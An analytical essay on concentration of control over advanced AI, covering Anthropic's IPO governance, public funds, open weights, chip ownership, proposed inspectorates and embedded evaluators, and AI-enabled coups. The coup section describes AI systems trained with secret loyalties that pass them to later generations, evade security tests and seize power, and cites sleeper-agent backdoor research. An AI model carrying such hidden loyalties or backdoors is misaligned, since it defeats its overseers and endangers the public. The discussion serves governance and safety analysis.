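Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The telephone company AT&T then had more than half a million shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1% of it. With so many small owners, the managers ran the company and in effect chose their own successors. Berle and Means estimated that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American non-financial corporations in this way.

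Spreading shares more widely gives each shareholder less control, which is a problem for distributed ownership. Somebody who owns a billionth of an AI company has almost no reason even to study its plans.

Shareholders have important control rights on paper. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that under American corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. But a company can give some shares more votes than others. Suppose the founders own 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other shareholders own 900 in total with one vote each. The founders have 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined, although they receive only 10% of any dividend.

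Founders with *k* votes per share have a majority of the votes if they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company and all other shares carry one vote. With ten votes per share, they could sell shares until they owned just over 9.1% and still have a majority. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind, with about 13% of the equity and about 61% of the votes.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But their control comes from a single special share, which they hold through their own company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote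 all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The founders' special share also keeps 50.1% of the voting rights no matter how much of their other stock they sell, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the public offering.

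However, the founders don't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's special share earns no income, and that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could. Under the trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

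Anthropic's public offering did little to spread ownership among ordinary people. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors. That is at most about 196 million shares out of roughly 13 billion, or 1.5% of the company.

One good argument for keeping control away from ordinary shareholders is that people who buy shares to make money may push a company to release systems sooner. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its leaders may make decisions that hurt profits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Anthropic's arrangement at least divides power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk. The argument gives some reason to trust the founders to be more careful than investors, but it offers no protection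 if the founders abuse their power.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the prospectus, shareholders will elect a third of the board each year, for three-year terms, once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. This would slow both a hostile takeover and any attempt by shareholders to remove a bad board.

### Public funds and pledged shares

A public fund could combine the votes of millions of people who would each be powerless alone. Meade's later plan, in *Agathotopia* (1989), would instead have given the state the income from about half the nation's capital and left private managers in charge. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed Britain's postwar approach, in which the state took control of industries without gaining much income from them.

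In August 2025, the American government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chip-maker Intel. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A public stake of this kind might benefit taxpayers, but it gives them hardly any say over the company.

AI companies have suggested public stakes too. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares to a fund for all American adults. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national funds with stakes in AI. By June 2026 Amodei had proposed sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing for cases of severe economic disruption, according to Goargula AI News (2026). Anthropic has also committed $200 million to outside research on AI's economic effects, including how to share the benefits (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026).

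On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise would allow five additions, for a total of 15%. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people.

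This is a gift rather than distributed ownership. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public receives no shares, no votes and no right to demand payment. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so probably nobody will vote the fund's shares. At the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person in the world.

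Anthropic has promised more details of how the fund will work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the founders' promise to donate 80% of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20% of the company's shares to public purposes. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that he would recommend "giving the shares directly to the public". That would give people property, but their votes would still be part of the 49.9%.

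Even a public fund established by law can pay its beneficiaries less than they expect. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend, but the legislature wouldn't fund it, and by 2020 the dividend was $992. Alaskans could vote against a governor who cut the dividend, but they couldn't make the state restore it.

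In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. Such a tax would leave billionaires with less to spend on politics. It could also force founders with ten votes a share to sell enough shares to lose their majority. It wouldn't change the outcome of votes at Anthropic, where the founders' majority doesn't depend on how much stock they own.

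### Access to models, and open weights

Most people who use advanced AI rent it. Access gives them some bargaining power. For example, a bookkeeper who can serve twice as many clients with a model's help earns more and pays more tax. But the company that rents her the model can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or start its own bookkeeping service.

A government can also cut off everyone's access to a model at once. According to Anthropic, the American government issued an export-control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

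Open weights give people much more independence. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy of a model that someone runs on their own chips, and that person can retrain it for any purpose, including to remove its safety training. This is why people who fear misuse by small groups tend to oppose open weights for the most capable models.

The issue became a political dispute in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, and some American officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models. A joint industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. News Anyway reports that 32 companies and organisations had signed by the first Friday evening, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that Google joined them the next day. Anthropic was the only major frontier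 developer that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. It has consistently argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards.

The letter's signatories asked for permission to publish weights but didn't commit to publishing any, so the letter doesn't show that they want to share control of their best systems. OpenAI signed while keeping its most powerful models private. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and companies that use AI can save money by running free ones. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because free models compete with the ones it sells.

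Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open models trail the best private ones by about four months. A student or a small business loses little by using a model that is four months behind, but in a struggle for power that delay could be decisive, especially if a lead helps whoever is ahead pull further ahead. The gap between open models and what a company has internally may also be longer, since outsiders can compare only the models they can test. Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3, but it can keep its next model private, so open models will stay this close only if their developers keep publishing them.

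### Who holds the chips

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model takes at least 18 of them. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a university or a city could afford this many, but few families could.

Chips also determine how many copies of a model someone can run, so open weights spread the quality of AI more evenly than the quantity. If a company runs a million copies of a model and a town runs ten, the company can do far more research, surveillance or hacking, even though both have the same weights.

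Companies own most of the large clusters of AI chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 clusters and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. About 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China. Their data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, but the concentration is so great that better data would probably show the same pattern.

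The companies that build the best models depend on others for chips. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which design chips, make them or run data centres. It has a class of shares for strategic partners that carries almost no votes, but a company that can withhold chips from Anthropic has influence over it even without votes.

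Altman has described how a leading developer might exploit this dependence. According to The News International, he told OpenAI's staff it would be "terrible" if a developer with self-improving AI gained overwhelming economic power and used it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning their AI chips. Shares in the losing companies would then be worth very little, however many people held them.

Drago and Laine use the scarcity of bronze in the ancient world to show how equipment can concentrate power. Only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Once people learned to work iron, which was plentiful, rulers could arm whole infantry armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI chips today are more like bronze than iron. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell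 or give away. But the slices would still be in somebody's data centre, and whoever ran it could stop providing them.

### Whether wide ownership would last

People who receive shares can sell them. From 1992 Russia gave almost all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. High inflation was destroying their savings, so many sold their vouchers cheaply to company managers and financiers. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. AI could create the same pressure to sell, because people who lost their jobs would need cash just when the shares were becoming more important to keep.

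Making the shares non-transferable would help. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. It later extended the ban indefinitely, unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Private companies restrict sales too. Before its public offering, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its shares without the board's approval was void, according to Caproasia. But a ban on sales would prevent a family with a medical emergency from selling its stake to pay the bill, so citizens' shares would need to pay a reliable income.

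A ban on selling shares preserves only the rights those shares carry. To restrain a company, citizens would also need votes that founders couldn't dilute, though not enough votes to manage it. It might be enough to let them veto a short list of decisions, such as helping police track political opponents or removing a model's safeguards against seizing power. A company can give voting power to a body with no money at stake, as Anthropic did with its trust. A citizens' body could hold a similar share, with members elected by the public or chosen by lot. The main danger is that a governing party could take over the body and use it to control the company.

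Confiscation is harder to prevent, because legal ownership protects people only if courts can enforce it against the government. In 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and the following year the government raised the official price to $35. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos after arresting its largest shareholder in 2003, and its main production business ended up with a state-owned rival.

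Supporters of distributed ownership can reply, probably correctly, that a government would find it harder to rob a hundred million voters than seven founders. But a government could take over the data centres and still pay everyone's dividends. Some scholars of oil states think rulers use generous welfare to keep their people politically quiet, and an AI dividend could work the same way. A family that lived on the dividend might have more to lose by protesting, unless it also had a share in the power to shut the data centres down.

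## The case for a few supervised developers

A body that supervises a handful of AI companies could instead hold the power to shut data centres down. Supporters want enough companies to check one another, but few enough for the supervisor to watch them all. They hope this would prevent anyone from ruling alone and keep AI that could be used as a weapon from spreading widely.

### Why a few might be safer than one or many

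Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of turning out bad, independently of the others, and a majority of decent developers can restrain the rest. A bad developer might still do harm before the others stop it. Worse, most of the developers might be bad, and then nobody could stop them.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance that most are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
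| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | almost zero |

Three developers are much less likely than one to leave the world with nobody to stop a tyrant. Going from five to twenty adds little further protection and more than doubles the chance that at least one of them is bad. A small number therefore looks best if one bad developer can do serious but survivable harm. If one could kill everybody, a single developer would still be safest. Supervision could also lower the 10% chance that any given developer is bad, and a supervisor can watch three companies more closely than twenty.

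A few developers can restrain each other only if they are about equally strong, because two weak ones can't restrain a strong one. Each also needs to know what the others have, which requires inspections. And they must not combine against everyone else, since three developers acting together would amount to a monopoly.

Strength and inspection also determine whether developers would keep a promise to slow down. If *n* equal developers keep it, each can expect 1/*n* of the eventual gains. If a developer that secretly breaks the promise wins everything with probability *q* and otherwise gets nothing, cheating offers a higher expected gain when *q* is greater than 1/*n*. A cheat would therefore need a better than one-in-three chance of winning among three developers, but only a better than one-in-ten chance among ten. Inspections lower *q* by giving the others time to respond, and an existing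 lead raises it. The calculation ignores the cheat's fear of a disaster, which would make cheating less attractive.

### Altman's three endgames

According to Infobae's summary of a report by The Information, Altman described to OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October 2026 three ways the race for advanced AI might end. In the first, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power.

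Altman called the second endgame the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The leading laboratories would merge, or work under a single organisation that supplied AI models to its member countries. The plan is patterned on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

In the third endgame, the "terrible" one, a single developer cuts off everyone else's chips. Altman named it the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The name seems to refer to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky gave burning all the world's AI chips as a rough example of how a first developer might stop others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, so the label is unfair to his current position. Inc. Russia reports that Altman included this endgame for completeness, and that some staff took it as a dig at Anthropic.

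Altman favours the inspectorate, according to The News International, but Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's position is still unclear and that a decision is due within a year. Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. A company with that priority will find it hard to keep any agreement that its rivals might break.

Other options include a partnership between America and its allies, a standards body that the companies set up themselves, and outside evaluators who work inside each company.

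| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Governments set the rules, and companies build the models | The agency and national regulators | A country that already has enough chips |
| Merged laboratory | A council of member countries | Auditors whom the council appoints | The country that hosts the data centres |
| US-led allied partnership | Mainly the United States | The member governments | The United States, or an ally that supplies essential equipment |
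| Companies' standards body | Its board and the founding companies | Auditors whom it accredits | Any company, as long as membership is voluntary |
| Evaluators inside each company | The company | The evaluators | The company, by limiting what they see |

### An inspectorate for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains how an inspectorate might grow out of national rules. A company would notify its government before any training run above a threshold of computing power, make a case that the run was safe, and let independent testers examine the model before release. An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced such rules and help its members share research and benefits. Countries without a certified regulatory system couldn't import the most advanced chips.

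Belfield thinks AI suits this treatment even better than nuclear technology does. An inspectorate could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could look for hidden training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors wouldn't need to see what it was computing to detect this.

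The plan depends on large training runs staying necessary, as Belfield acknowledges. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. If that continues, a developer three years from now could match today's best model with 1/27 of the computing power. Inspectors who watched only the largest runs might miss that developer's run.

A second problem is that the inspectors would mostly watch people build models rather than use them. Training a leading model takes months, so inspectors have time to notice it. But a government or company that wants to use an existing model against its opponents doesn't need a new training run.

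Inspectors also can't force a powerful country to obey. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The two countries that matter most in AI haven't agreed to admit inspectors at all. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's proposal for one an attempt to uphold America's "monopolistic hegemony". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of inspections.

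Other countries might begin without them. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, let companies sell to their combined markets only after independent tests and audits. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to outline it at a meeting in Florida in December 2026 (*King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, The National, 2026). Restricting market access could work on a company that needs foreign customers, but not on a state that keeps its best system for itself.

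### One laboratory or several

Merging the AI laboratories into one, on the model of CERN, would remove their reason to race one another. But CERN is a poor guide to how a merged AI laboratory would behave, because CERN publishes its results and nobody could use them to rule a country. A merged AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous models secret. It would also be a monopoly, which supporters of several developers want to avoid.

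Supporters can reply that the member countries would control it jointly, so none could use it alone. That is a safeguard as long as every country follows the rules. But if the host country's army seized the data centres, the other members' votes on the council would do little to stop that country from using the models. Spreading the data centres across several countries would help only if no single site could run the best models by itself.

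The merged laboratory remains an idea. Hassabis suggested it about ten years ago, but by July 2026 he was proposing a standards body that would leave the companies separate.

A smaller merger would combine only the Western laboratories. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might frighten China into racing harder. Spies would have fewer sites to attack, but each would be a more valuable target.

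The two effects on racing are hard to weigh. If three companies with equal numbers of chips pooled them, the joint project would have three times as many as each company had before. For companies whose stock of chips triples each year, that equals one year's growth. The project could spend that extra year on safety, or its lead could alarm China.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that one Western project would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. With several projects, companies can check the government as well as one another, and outsiders have more than one source of information about what AI can do. This seems right, although the advantage shrinks if the companies all depend on the same government for contracts and permits.

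Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and companies as an alternative to projects run by technology giants or a single country. It would begin with a pilot, attract more money if that went well, take in the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse. Access to chips would give allies and companies a reason to join. However, once it had absorbed the other projects, it would be the kind of single Western project that Hadshar and Davidson worry about.

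The allies' ability to restrain America would depend on the voting rules. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, offers a possible model. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had. America could therefore block these decisions but couldn't make them alone. A similar rule for AI would protect the allies only if America couldn't leave and take the models with it.

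Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an alliance in which democracies would share chips, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules, but each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. This preserves more independent holders than Belfield's partnership does. It also requires allies to agree about whom to exclude, and they don't always. The National reports that a new American proposal to restrict China's access to chips has drawn opposition in the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

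### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' own design is the closest to starting. Hassabis published a plan in July 2026 for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that laboratories would fund and the American government would back, but with independent technical experts holding a majority on its board. Developers would submit their models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in America, including foreign and open models. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

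The government's part in this plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but work stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

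Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to call their AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. In September its organisers hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself, since a government centre already does some of this. In October the founders still disagreed on key questions, according to Inc. Russia.

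Without the government, the body would be voluntary and would lack much of what makes FINRA effective, including the power to compel its members and oversight by a public agency. Brokers that deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions.

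The authority may also struggle to find independent experts. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, which already evaluates Anthropic. The authority could end up accrediting auditors on the advice of someone who runs an auditing organization.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside a company might hear about a dangerous project that an outside inspector would miss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed in September that every leading developer give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks for similar reasons. Amodei called this access the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down. The later steps in his proposal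 are common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that other evaluators get less access, and that those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

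METR's staff can't see customers' data, privileged legal material or the designs of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These restrictions are reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but they could keep METR from detecting abuse. If a government customer used a model to track its opponents, for example, the evidence might be in the customer's data.

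The companies also choose their own evaluators, and they might not invite back one that embarrassed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, thinks evaluators aren't getting quite the full access that was promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property (Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic also redacted the evidence that METR found most useful in its November study.

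A law could fix some of this by letting a public body choose the evaluators and set their access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, independent audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law looks unlikely in the short run. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has ruled out seeking legislation, Infobae reports, and the accord that six technology companies signed in September has no means of enforcement.

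### Whether the few would become a cartel

Zuckerberg and Huang argue that the new rules would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Both have an interest in saying so, since Meta trails the leaders and Nvidia sells chips to everyone. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety fears are genuine, but he also points out that cheaper rivals threaten their business (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

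A standard economic model shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose *n* equal companies agree on a price and split a monopoly's profit equally each year. A company that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one year, but the price war that follows leaves nobody with any. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if a company values next year's profit at no less than 1 − 1/*n* of this year's. That threshold is 50% with two companies, 67% with three and 90% with ten. Price agreements, like safety agreements, are therefore easier to keep when there are fewer companies, and inspections can help with both by exposing cheats.

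Companies can do some safety work together without becoming a cartel. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In 2014 the government issued guidance that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq notes that this guidance doesn't settle whether companies could coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which slowing down together would require. Regulators would probably treat an agreement among three car makers to delay better engines as a conspiracy.

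The best reply is that governments should set the pace so that companies don't have to make a private deal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. Public rules can still favour big companies, which can better afford to comply. California's and New York's AI laws impose some duties only on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the costs of complying, according to Lawfare.

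High prices are also a much smaller danger than tyranny. The most dangerous collusion is political, such as three developers jointly supporting a government that promises to keep competitors out. Antitrust law is a weak defence against this because the government that enforces it would benefit from the collusion.

### Who supervises the supervisor

A supervisor strong enough to stop every developer shares control of the technology, since it helps decide who may use it. The American government showed this power when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. TechCentral reports that critics fear Hassabis's standards body would merely give Washington a smoother way to do the same. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

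The power to stop models is less dangerous than the power to command them, which is the idea behind Buterin's soft pause. But an official who can block some companies and spare others can choose which one becomes a monopoly, or threaten to block a company unless it cooperates. A supervisor should therefore have to apply the same published test to every developer, and companies should be able to challenge its decisions in court.

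Amodei also thinks neither governments nor companies can be trusted with AI on their own. He would let the government block a model only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes those dangers worse. Tests by outside experts would inform the decision, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. These limits would help, but a biased official could still find an excuse to block a model, because nearly any advanced model poses some cyber risk.

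None of the four grounds covers a government that uses a safe, obedient model to seize power. Amodei proposes separate rules for that, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and a requirement that courts and legislatures oversee such weapons elsewhere. A government supervisor can't be relied on to enforce those rules against its own government.

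## Whether AI would weaken elections, courts and other checks

A government that wants to break its own rules still needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers to carry out its orders, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, some tank crews sided with the crowd outside, and the coup collapsed within three days.

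Elections and courts depend on officials who are willing to act against a president. A judge has no army, so a ruling against a president works only if officials obey it. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and the security services then take orders from the winner. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only the president, the country could still hold elections and its judges could still rule, but neither might constrain the president.

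### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They wrote that this would take far more capable systems than existed then. Even now, no army could replace its soldiers with machines.

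One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but developers could build AI systems that always obeyed one person. Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

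A leader could also use loyal AI officials to take over more slowly, through surveillance, censorship and the harassment of opponents. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even the people who had supported the takeover. The group of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, which selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, could shrink almost to zero.

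AI could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no human employee sees the instruction. That generation designs the one after it and passes on the same loyalty. Years later, the company's technology runs military robots, which pass every security test and then seize the capital when the chief executive orders them to.

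Researchers have already built crude versions of such a system. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. The experiment doesn't show, however, that a loyalty could pass through several generations of AI without weakening or being detected.

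Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. An executive or official with sole access to such systems could use them to design weapons, plan a political campaign or hack into the army's existing robots. Someone attempting a coup might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

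Sole access would make the other two dangers worse, because someone with much better AI than the inspectors could hide a secret loyalty from them. The risk is therefore much higher if one project is far ahead. But Forethought thinks executives and officials could still abuse their positions if several companies had similar systems.

### Why the number of participants matters

A plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. If the participants act independently, the chance that at least one exposes the plot follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of many holders of the technology abuses it.

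| Participants | Chance of exposure if each has a 1% chance of exposing the plot | Chance of exposure if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and it may be too high for some kinds of abuse. Many FBI agents took part in COINTELPRO, yet it stayed secret for 15 years. Those agents mostly believed in the work, and an agency can also tell each employee too little to reveal the whole operation. But plotters need obedience as well as secrecy. The Soviet plotters of 1991 kept their secret until the coup began, then failed because too few people obeyed them.

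This formula would not fit AI systems well, because a thousand copies of one model aren't a thousand independent participants. Most of the copies will try to report a plot if the model is disposed to, and perhaps none will if it isn't. An army of people nearly always includes some who would refuse to fire on a crowd, but in an army of identical machines, either all or none might refuse. Whoever trains the model would decide whether the machines refuse, a decision that thousands of soldiers now make separately.

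### Checks that work slowly

Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At four months, the length would double six times between elections, so if AI could do one-hour tasks at one election, it could do 64-hour tasks at the next.

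However, AI that can work on tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a government 64 times as powerful, since the government also needs chips, machines and money. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The 64-fold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. Seven months, about the average from 2019 to 2025, gives only 11-fold growth in two years. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives almost 300-fold growth.

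Even at the slowest of these rates, voters would judge a government partly on how it had used systems that were now obsolete. The newest systems might give it options that nobody had discussed during the campaign.

Courts have a similar problem. Forethought thinks advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If a judge gave the government two weeks to answer a complaint, its AI planners could do 14 months to 14 years of thinking in that time. They would get less far ahead in practice, because they would still have to wait for people, equipment and events, but they could prepare for every likely ruling before the judge made one.

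### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

The American government and Anthropic spent most of 2026 fighting over who decides what the military may do with AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

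On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

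Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day.

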